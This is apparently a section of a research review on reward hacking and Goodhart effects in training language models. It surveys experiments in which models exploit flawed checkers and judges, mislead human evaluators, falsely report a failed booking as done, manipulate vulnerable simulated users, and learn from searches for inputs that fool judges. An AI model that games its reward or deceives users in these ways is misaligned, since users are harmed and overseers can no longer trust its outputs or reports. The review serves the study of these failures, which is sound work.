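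Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors of this kind one at a time. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums perfectly, so they knew the true accuracy throughout and could make the checker err by a rule of their choice. Training used a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four answers per problem. The design isolates exploitable errors, though the paper doesn't use the four-way division of Goodhart effects.

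The table shows the percentage of 500 further problems that the trained models solved in one attempt. Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

| The checker's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 20% of right answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
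| Rejects right answers that contain a certain formula symbol | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack the symbol | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors never reversed learning, which is what Rad and colleagues predict when J is positive. Systematic false negatives mostly did little lasting damage either, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then got better at the sums, though after a longer delay.

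Systematic false positives did much more harm. With "Certainly" as the trigger, the model learned to open with that word and then work out the sum. Once every answer contained the word, every answer earned the same reward and learning stalled. This Qwen model still solved 90.0% of problems within 16 attempts, close to the 91.0% of the model trained with a correct checker, so the plateau had mainly made it less reliable. With "python" as the trigger, the model solved only 4.0% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 86.2% before training.

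The checker's initial error rate would not have predicted this. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points, whereas training can collapse on a flaw that causes very few errors at first. In another comparison, the researchers restricted the checker that accepted near misses to those above the true value or to those below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. Ranking these checkers by J before training would therefore put them in the wrong order.

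### Frequency and conditional advantage

To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues looked at two properties of a trigger in the untrained model, its frequency and its conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would earn from a correct checker.

Suppose the model gets 20% of its sums right. If we treat all its answers as one large group, the standard deviation of the true rewards is 0.4, so a right answer has an advantage of 2 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. If answers containing a certain phrase are right 30% of the time, the phrase's conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they are right only 10% of the time, it is −0.25. For a phrase found in 12% of answers, frequency times conditional advantage is 0.03 in the first case and −0.03 in the second.

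The researchers trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the main patterns:

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.24 | 0.029 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
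| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.23 | −0.029 | 2% |

The model rewarded for "reason step by" repeated its instructions, which contain those words, instead of answering. The model rewarded for "to the result" used the phrase whenever it added a number, and usually still reached the right answer.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the experiment as showing that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two factors. Egashira and colleagues keep the factors separate, and these examples support doing so. The phrase with a small negative product did the least harm, while both phrases with positive products held accuracy near 70%. A phrase that tends to appear with right answers spreads even if it starts out fairly rare, because a correct reward and the flawed one both reinforce it. A phrase that tends to appear with wrong answers has to spread before the model learns to avoid the bad answers that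 contain it. If it is common enough, training collapses; otherwise it dies out and the flaw has no effect.

"Rare" is relative here, since all the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of answers at the start. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were correct.

### Why a trigger has to outbid honest answers

When the "python" trigger earned a reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi suggest the trigger's conditional advantage was too low, but conditional advantage depends only on true verdicts, so it doesn't change with how often the trigger is rewarded.

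A likelier explanation is that the trigger must earn more than the model's other answers. If the trigger pays with probability a, its answers are otherwise wrong, and the checker accepts a share q of all answers, then its average advantage under the flawed checker is (a − q)/√(q(1 − q)). While the trigger is rare, q is roughly the model's honest accuracy:

| How often the trigger pays | Honest accuracy 20% | Honest accuracy 80% |
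|---|---|---|
| Always | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Half of the time | +0.75 | −0.75 |

A trigger that always earns the reward is worth using throughout training. One that earns it half of the time is worth using only until the model gets half of its sums right, and the model may not learn to use a rare trigger before then.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) supports this account with a study of flaws in real judges. It used seven language models that judge mathematics answers and sometimes accept empty or boilerplate text. The untrained model had produced such text only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers fine-tuned it to give each of 14 kinds of bad answer at a chosen rate, rather than planting flaws in the judges.

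They predicted that training would first exploit the kind of answer with the highest product of starting frequency and acceptance rate. Suppose one kind makes up 4% of answers and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, while another makes up 1% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the first kind receives about 3.1 rewards per step and the second about 2.3. Training should therefore exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at three times the rate.

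Models exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the kind of answer with the highest product came first in all 12. The kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6, and the most frequent kind in 2. All 12 runs used hard problems, where the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers at the start. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, so an accepted exploit had less than half the advantage. In a further run, a kind of answer that the judge accepted 30% of the time never spread, because the judge was already accepting 26% of all answers.

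The results come from one small model whose bad habits the researchers had strengthened, so they show which flaw the model found first in training, not how often it would have found one without that strengthening. They also show that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of whether it will be exploited. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

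Blocking the exploited flaw achieved little. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the winning kind of answer, another kind took over, with a delay of 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which retraining a judge on its discovered errors worked better. Over ten runs, retraining cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42, and it prevented all eight collapses seen on two datasets. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

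### How often a trusted checker must step in

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the flawed checker with the correct one at regular intervals. This is the most direct test of whether outcome grounding can make up for an exploitable flaw in a proxy, because it varies only the amount of grounding and keeps the flaw, the task and the true goal the same.

For flaws that caused a plateau, using the correct checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the flaw that caused a collapse, using it on one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, while using it on one step in two prevented the collapse. The amount needed for prevention is therefore between 10% and 50% of steps, or 12,800 to 64,000 verdicts from the correct checker over 500 steps with 256 answers each.

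A small share of trusted steps can end a plateau because the flawed checker eventually stops affecting training. Once every answer contains the trigger, the checker rewards all four answers to a problem equally, so none has an advantage. The model then learns only from the trusted steps, which reward correct sums. In the earlier calculation about tampering, the outcome needed more than 70% of the weight because more tampering always brought more reward, whereas a pass-or-fail reward has a maximum.

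The collapse is harder to prevent because the flawed steps push the model away from right answers before the trigger reaches that ceiling. If the trusted checker is used too late, there may be few right answers left to reward. At 20% accuracy, 59% of groups of four contain both right and wrong answers. At 2% accuracy, only about 8% do, and in nearly all the others the trusted checker rejects every answer, which gives the model nothing to learn from.

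In most cases the trigger persisted even when accuracy recovered. The flawed checker's false-positive rate still rose to 1, because the model learned to combine the trigger with correct working. The trusted checker looks only at the final answer, so it does not penalise a correct sum that contains an odd word. The leftover trigger is harmless for these sums, but the flawed checker can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. A developer could not safely rely on it again or use it to monitor the model.

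The experiment's grounding was unusually favourable because the trusted checker was G itself, with no delay or noise. A designer who had to wait a month for each outcome would be correcting a model that had long since changed. It is also unclear how much the flawed steps contributed once the trigger had spread. A run with only the trusted steps would show whether a developer gains anything by keeping flawed steps between the trusted ones.

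### Biases planted in a judge

For open-ended tasks, the checker is usually a language model applying a list of criteria. The CHERRL experiments in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gave answers a bonus for one planted feature at a time. The researchers judged that exploitation began at the step where the biased score diverged from the clean score and the feature became common among high-scoring answers.

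They also used an odds ratio to measure how strongly each feature was associated with success during the first 60 steps. This is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
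| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instruction following | A set format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instruction following | Blessing phrases | – | Never |
| Healthcare | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Healthcare | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Healthcare | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Healthcare | A set format | – | Never |

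Within each task, the model learned to exploit features sooner when they went with success. This fits the results with trigger phrases, since the odds ratio and conditional advantage both measure whether a feature accompanies good answers. However, there were only six runs, and features also differ in how often the model uses them. This may be why the model exploited blessing phrases first in healthcare but never in instruction following.

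Finding a flaw and fully exploiting it were separate problems. In five of the six runs, the planted feature spread quickly once exploitation began. The exception was the set format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked to use that format, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Training found flaws sooner with a larger bonus, but features with lower odds ratios still took longer to find.

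Exploitation can take time to start, so a periodic check can come too early to detect it. A developer who compared the biased judge with a trusted one at step 400 of the self-praise runs would have found no exploitation, although it started less than 100 steps later.

### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

The planted bias can also be the whole reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but scored its answers only on length, number of citations and amount of legal jargon, not on correctness.

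On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0%, which is chance, to 7.2%. The model had mostly stopped answering in the required form, with the share of responses that ended in a usable "yes" or "no" dropping from 90.0% to 10.9%. It was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, compared with 55.6% of those it answered before training, but that sample is too small to show that its legal reasoning survived. On a smaller test set, it answered five questions and got one right.

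Sahoo and Shenk compare the result to a lawyer who sounds impressive and commits to nothing, and they prove that never answering is optimal under such a score, given some assumptions. They acknowledge a more mundane explanation, that the software may have cut off the answer. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, and the software stopped responses at 256 tokens. The score kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens, and by the end of training responses were filling the whole limit. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would separate the two explanations.

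Sahoo and Shenk propose adding a correctness term to the reward but don't test it. The term would give 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, multiplied by a weight. They estimate that the weight would have to exceed about 2 before a bare correct answer could score as well as a long, jargon-filled response. A weight of only 0.1 could be enough to make the model end a long response with an answer. A model that is right 55.6% of the time gains an average of 0.11 points by answering, before weighting, and loses only about 0.01 points by giving up two words of padding. That might restore the answers without removing the padding, much as the trusted checker restored correct sums without removing the trigger.

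This experiment shows how badly an ungrounded score can fail, but it does not isolate a mechanism. It used one model, one random seed and one set of weights, and three features changed at once alongside a length limit.

### Is a policy that stumbles on a flaw an adversary?

Many people would say these models game their checkers, which suggests adversarial Goodhart. Training arguably supplies the two things an adversary needs in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, a goal of its own and some knowledge of the proxy. The designer's reward creates the incentive, as in a cobra effect, and the trained model acts as though it wanted the reward and knew how to get it.

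The flaws that the models missed are evidence against this. An agent that knew about a trigger would use it however rare it was. "Let me verify" guaranteed a reward, yet the model stopped writing it. The instruction-tuned model could surely have written "python" but never did. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the model exploited the judge's weakest point first only half of the time. One would expect these results from a blind search that can reinforce only what the model already does.

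If no adversary is involved, the failures need another label, which depends on the trigger. Phrases such as "to the result" look causal, because they are associated with right answers in the model's natural output but adding them to an answer doesn't make the sum correct. "Reason step by" was associated with wrong answers from the start, so there was no helpful association for training to remove. It fits the extremal label better, because the checker was fairly reliable on the untrained model's answers and became useless once training had moved the model to answers that nearly all contained the phrase. The legal model's long responses could fit either label. In Fronsdal's division, all the models here would count as naive, whatever the type of flaw.

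The distinction affects which defences work. Keeping flaws secret may hinder an adversary, but these models learned to exploit many of them in training without being told about them. Flawed checkers were protected when the model rarely produced the trigger or when honest answers earned more reward. Rarity would not protect a checker from an optimiser that could read the checker's code.

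## Optimisers that know the proxy and search for its flaws

The language models that learned to exploit planted triggers found them by trial and error. An adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense knows what the designer measures and has its own reasons to defeat that measure. An experiment on adversarial Goodhart should therefore vary what the optimiser knows about the measure, or its reasons to defeat it, while keeping the measure's flaw the same.

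In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of Campbell's law, the regulator has a goal G_R and selects on the metric M_R = G_R + X, where X is error. The agent has a different goal, G_A, and selects first, using the metric M_A = G_A · X.

Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores at least 1 on a test, and an agency decides which applicants take it. Half of the applicants are skilled (G_R = 1) and half are not (G_R = −1). Each score is G_R plus an error of −2, 0 or 2, all equally likely. The agency gains from placing half of the applicants (G_A = 1), loses from placing the others (G_A = −1), and knows whose scores will be too high. Without the agency, two-thirds of the people hired are skilled.

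Now suppose the agency sends only applicants for whom G_A · X is 2. These are applicants the agency favours and the test overrates, and applicants the agency doesn't favour and the test underrates. The employer hires all of the favoured applicants and none of the others. Only half of those hired are skilled, no better than hiring at random. Nobody altered a score, and the agency sent equal numbers of favoured and unfavoured applicants, so its list would look unbiased to an auditor.

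In the cobra-effect models, the regulator gives the agent a motive by rewarding it according to the metric, which changes its goal from G_A to G_A + M_R. In the normal version, the agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects harder among existing cases, which makes regressional or extremal effects worse. Removing the reward should stop both kinds of cobra effect, but it wouldn't stop the agency, which already had its own motive.

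### How much weight the outcome needs

A small model shows when grounding should deter gaming. An agent chooses an amount of real work, a, and an amount of gaming, g. The proxy counts both, so M = a + g, but gaming harms the goal, so G = a − hg. A share L of the reward comes from the outcome, which for now is G itself, and the rest comes from M. The reward is:

(1 − L)(a + g) + L(a − hg) = a + [1 − L(1 + h)]g

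A unit of work always earns 1. A unit of gaming earns 1 − L(1 + h), which reaches zero when L is 1/(1 + h). If h is 1, gaming stops once half of the reward comes from the outcome. If h is 4, a fifth is enough, because each unit of gaming lowers the outcome more. If gaming does no harm to the goal (h = 0), the designer has to drop the proxy to stop it.

This threshold assumes that work and gaming have separate costs, a²/2 and g²/2, so the agent games whenever gaming has a positive return. It chooses a = 1 and g = 1 − L(1 + h), or g = 0 if that expression is negative. If work and gaming drew on one fixed budget of effort, any positive L would stop gaming, because a unit of effort would always earn more from work than from gaming.

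The agent's knowledge affects how much each unit of gaming adds to the proxy. If each unit adds s, the threshold weight on the outcome becomes s/(s + h). With h = 1, an agent that doesn't know the scoring rule and guesses correctly a fifth of the time has an expected s of 0.2, so a weight of 17% is enough to deter it. An agent that searches the proxy and finds a flaw worth 10 points per unit raises the threshold to 91%. A weight of 50%, chosen after studying a weaker flaw, would not deter this agent.

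Now let the agent falsify the outcome record too. A unit of falsification, b, raises the recorded outcome by 1, harms G by as much as a unit of gaming, and costs kb²/2 in total for an amount b. The agent chooses b = L/k, so it falsifies more as the outcome gets more weight. With h = 1, the true goal comes out as follows:

| Weight on the outcome (L) | Gaming of the proxy (g) | G, record secure | G, k = 4 | G, k = 1 | G, k = 0.25 |
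|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −3 |

Gaming of the proxy still stops at a weight of one half. More weight only encourages falsification, so one half is the best weight. If k is below one half, however, falsification is so easy that any grounding is worse than none. With k = 1 and a reward based entirely on the outcome, the recorded outcome is 2 while G is 0, the same score and G that rewarding the original proxy alone would have given.

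### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya that varied both the incentive to game a decision rule and people's knowledge of the rule. The experiment was modelled on lending apps that assess applicants by how they use their phones. A revised version of the paper with updated estimates, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), cites a press report of a scammer who spent months studying such a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

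Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to characteristics such as income. The proxy was an app's prediction of the characteristic from a week of phone use. The goal was to pay each person the amount that matched their answers in an earlier survey. Sending fewer texts for a week doesn't change a person's income, so a change in phone use could raise the payment without changing the amount the person was due.

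In control weeks, payment didn't depend on phone use. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen amount for each unit of a single behaviour, such as a call received. Some amounts were negative, and the largest positive amount was eight times the smallest. These weeks showed how easily people could change each behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues had also held focus groups to find the best ways to do this, and discussed these methods with participants when they joined. The researchers compare this to hiring friendly hackers to look for security weaknesses.

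In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app's prediction put them in a target group, such as high earners. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) describes two information conditions. Some participants learned only the target and the reward, while others also saw the payment formula and a calculator with sliders. The researchers also randomised whether payments followed a standard rule or one designed to withstand gaming.

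The robust rule is designed to account for how people will respond to it. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, and changing the behaviour by x costs a person cx²/2, that person changes it by β/c. Under the standard method, the designer chooses β to predict well from natural behaviour, while under the robust method, the designer chooses it to predict well after these changes. If everyone changed by the same amount, the designer could subtract that amount's value from every payment. Differences in ability cause the damage, because a high score could then mean either a high income or a talent for gaming, so the participants' gaming added noise to the proxy. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

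Texts sent were about 14 times as easy to change as calls made. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule deducted 0.107 cents.

The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in payments, in dollars, averaged across all the target characteristics:

| Rule | No incentive | Incentive, rule hidden | Incentive, rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
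| Standard | 3.66 | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Robust | 3.74 | 3.71 | 4.13 |

The incentive did little harm until people knew the rule. Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 points). The disclosed robust rule had an error 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule (standard error 4.2 points). When participants knew the rule, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% when they didn't.

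By design, this experiment isolates the cobra-effect form of adversarial Goodhart, because people faced the same rule with and without an incentive, and with and without knowing the rule. However, nobody received a hidden rule after seeing a disclosed one for the same characteristic, so disclosure is partly confounded with experience, as disclosed weeks tended to come later. The errors without an incentive may also look slightly too small, because they were measured on the data used to fit the rules.

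The rules were weak predictors before anyone gamed them. A larger set of phone behaviours explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Björkegren and colleagues' model had predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rule, much more than the $4.64 they observed. Ordinary participants with a week to respond may have gamed the rule less effectively than the model assumed, and a lender can't count on someone with 30 SIM cards doing the same.

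### Retraining against people who respond

The robust rule relied on observed responses to incentives, but the reward contained no outcome. A designer could instead keep retraining the standard rule on people's latest behaviour, with correct labels. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, and the most predictive one was also the easiest to fake.

The first rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. The retrained rule had an error of 1.9 on the new training data and 1,491 in use. The next rule's error in use was again about 4,200. Each retraining corrected for the previous round's gaming but created an incentive to game something else. The robust rule had a much higher error on the training data, 7.3, but an error of only 6.9 in use.

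Retraining on the data from every round can break this cycle. In a similar simulation with different settings, Björkegren and colleagues found that this reduced the error in use from about 3,960 to 626 after one round and 8.4 after two. The robust rule had an error of 1.9 from the start. Pooling data across rounds worked best in Wolf and colleagues' repeated rounds of RLHF, although the policy there had no goal of its own that the researchers could identify.

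The robust method requires an estimate of how hard it is for people to change each behaviour, and a designer may not be able to run an experiment to measure this. Asking people is cheaper. In the 2020 paper, estimates from 177 people, including researchers and online workers, correlated at 0.75 with the measured difficulty, although they underestimated it. Björkegren and colleagues also built rules from survey answers. For income, these rules achieved about 80% of the improvement that the model predicted using the measured difficulty, but for intelligence they achieved none.

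Gaming can improve predictions when the people whom the designer wants to reward are also the best at gaming, because their response to the rule helps to identify them. A rule that ignored every behaviour people could change would lose that information.

### Searching a judge for mistakes

Someone can search a model that acts as a judge for flaws directly, by submitting many inputs that don't deserve to pass, keeping those the judge accepts, and using them to guide further search. Gupta and Joshi collect the results of several studies that do this.

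Zhao and colleagues tested judges on short, generic inputs that contained no answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. The rates were much lower for GPT-4o (14.6%) and o1 (6.0%), but larger judges weren't reliably safer. Li and colleagues used each judge's output probabilities to search for inputs it would wrongly accept, and raised the false-positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations. The survey treats these rates as an upper limit. More realistic additions to an answer produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% in judges based on Llama, and at most 23% in those based on Qwen and Gemma.

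Huang and colleagues found that judges that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 77.9% of cases, while judges that output only a classification resisted them well.

Rajan's audit of coding tests comes closer to measuring the effect of knowledge. On a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an attacker with a single attempt got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of tasks, and an attacker who could keep trying did so on 28.5%. The tests were the same, so the difference comes from the extra attempts and what the attacker learned from them. Separating these two effects would take a third attacker with as many attempts as the second but no feedback.

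A reward model that resists one kind of search may not resist another. A gradient attack uses the model's internal workings to find the changes to an input that raise its score fastest. Tiwari and colleagues found that a reward model that scores the steps of a solution resisted such attacks, yet a language model trained against it learned to exploit it. This may be because gradient attacks often produce strange text, while training can find fluent answers that sound right. That would fit the rephrasing test from the same work, in which much of the gain in reward depended on wording.

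### Repaired judges and a fooled gold judge

Designers can add the inputs found by a search to a judge's training data. When Li and colleagues did this, false positives during training became much rarer, although a new search could still fool the resulting judges. The median number of false positives per run fell from 168 to 40. The mean fell more, so much of the average improvement came from a few very bad runs. Zhao and colleagues reduced the false-positive rate to 0.1% for the inputs they had identified, but they didn't test their judge in training.

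A search can also exploit flaws in the measure of G. Gupta and Joshi describe *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trained language models against various judges and used a stronger gold judge to measure real quality. When the training judge did not reason before giving its verdict, the trained models exploited it, whatever the judge's size. Models trained against judges that did reason first were rated highly by the gold judge, but only because they had learned to write answers that fooled it too. One of these models reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that also relies on a model's judgement.

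A plot of proxy and gold scores would have shown both rising together, just as they would if the optimisation had succeeded. Adding more judges may not help much. According to the survey, Kohli found that the errors of nine leading judges were so similar that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. An experiment on adversarial failure therefore needs a measure of G that doesn't share the proxy's weaknesses, such as the result of running a program or a check by people who know which kinds of deception to look for.

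### Why a fixed audit understates the problem

Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the bad answers that an auditor might try. An auditor who tries 100 has about a 10% chance of finding a mistake. An optimiser that tries 10,000 will find about ten bad answers that the judge accepts, and it can then submit one of them every time. If it does, the judge's false-positive rate on the answers it receives rises from 0.1% to 100%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

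If the designer repairs that mistake, the optimiser can move on to the other nine. A second audit using the original test inputs would show an improvement but give little evidence about what a new search could find. The effort model has a similar weakness because the designer sets the outcome's weight using the value of the best known flaw, while the agent responds to the best flaw it can find.

Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has directly measured how far fixed audits understate exploitable errors in training. The success rate of a direct search, by contrast, may overstate the risk from an optimiser that learns only by trial and error, because the search can find inputs that a language model would almost never produce in training. Shihab and colleagues say their 54.6% reduction in reward hacking might not carry over to real systems, partly because agents might learn to evade detection,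 but they didn't test such agents.

None of these studies varied how much of the reward came from outcomes, so the thresholds in the effort model remain untested. A fair test would need an adversarial arm with these features:

- Informed and uninformed optimisers face the same proxy and the same flaw. With language models, the uninformed one should receive an equally long description of something irrelevant, so that the prompts differ only in what they reveal.
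- Some informed optimisers gain nothing from a high score, which separates the effect of knowledge from the effect of the incentive.
- All optimisers get the same number of attempts and the same feedback, and the researcher reports the damage at several search budgets.
- The adversary searches after the designer has chosen a defence, and searches again after every repair.
- The adversary can attack the outcome record by any route that would exist in real use, and the researcher measures how much effort this takes.
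- The researcher measures G by a separate route that the adversary can't reach, and checks a sample by hand.

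## Asking evaluators after the outcome is known

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution, and none of the shop's three televisions has it. The customer will buy nothing if the chatbot admits this, but will buy a television and leave a high rating if the chatbot falsely claims that it has 8K. That rating depends on how good the customer expects the television to be, and the false claim raised that expectation. A customer who rated the chatbot a week later would know that the television lacks 8K.

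Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared training on these two kinds of feedback. They call the value behind the early rating foresight value and the value behind the late one hindsight value. Let s be the true state of the world after the conversation, z the user's state of mind and θ the user's preferences. EU(s, z; θ) is the utility the user can expect from acting on that state of mind in that world. The two values are then:

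- Foresight value: the average of EU(s, z; θ) when s follows the user's belief, b(s | z)
- Hindsight value: the average of EU(s, z; θ) when s follows a world model's belief, P(s | w)

A world model is a program that predicts outcomes, here from its own information w. In both formulas, z affects what the user does, but it also affects how well the user expects things to go only in the first.

In the television example, suppose that buying a set that meets the requirement is worth 1, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the customer is 95% sure that the false claim is true, the claim has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and a hindsight value of −1. Admitting that no set has 8K is worth 0 on both measures. Training therefore favours the lie if it uses foresight values and the admission if it uses hindsight values.

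### Evaluators who miss the mistake

Evaluators can misjudge an answer even when they have everything they need to check it except time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, or ten minutes for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

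| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

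In other cases, the user has no way to check. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

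In a therapy task, only 2% of the simulated users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who checked its behaviour with typical users would have found few problems.

### A chatbot that knows the catalogue

Liang and colleagues built three simulated advice tasks, covering shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each scenario has three options, and each option has a price and eight features that are present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees the full table of prices and features. The user has one essential requirement but can't see the features, so has to ask the chatbot.

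This design makes the true utility computable. It is 0 if the user chooses nothing and −1 if the chosen option fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid. A user who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable option costs $800 gets a utility of 0.8.

A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. For each task, the researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller assistants. They varied what the evaluator knew when comparing the conversations:

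- With immediate feedback, the evaluator knew only the conversation.
- With partial hindsight, the evaluator also learned whether the chosen option met the requirement.
- With full hindsight, which the researchers call oracle hindsight, the evaluator had all the outcome information.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. The researchers trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that optimises against a reward model, and with DPO, which learns directly from the comparisons. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

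| Feedback and algorithm | User rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Immediate, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Immediate feedback produced nearly perfect ratings, but following the advice was worse than buying nothing. Partial hindsight lowered ratings and made utility positive, and full hindsight aligned ratings with utility.

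The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight, on 200 people, 100 per version, across ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about features or prices and received answers the models had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

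| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the models. For the model trained on immediate feedback, those ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

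This is good evidence that the two models affect real people differently, at least in these ten scenarios. It is weaker evidence about collecting hindsight ratings from real users, because both models learned from simulated users. Participants also didn't buy a television or live with one. They read the outcome on a screen, in a session that typically lasted about five minutes.

The benefit extended beyond shopping. On the hallucination tasks in the TrustLLM benchmark, the original Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44. Training on shopping conversations with hindsight feedback raised this to 0.50, while training with immediate feedback resulted in 0.43. The hindsight model may therefore have learned something more general than how to describe products accurately.

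### Which mechanism the experiment isolates

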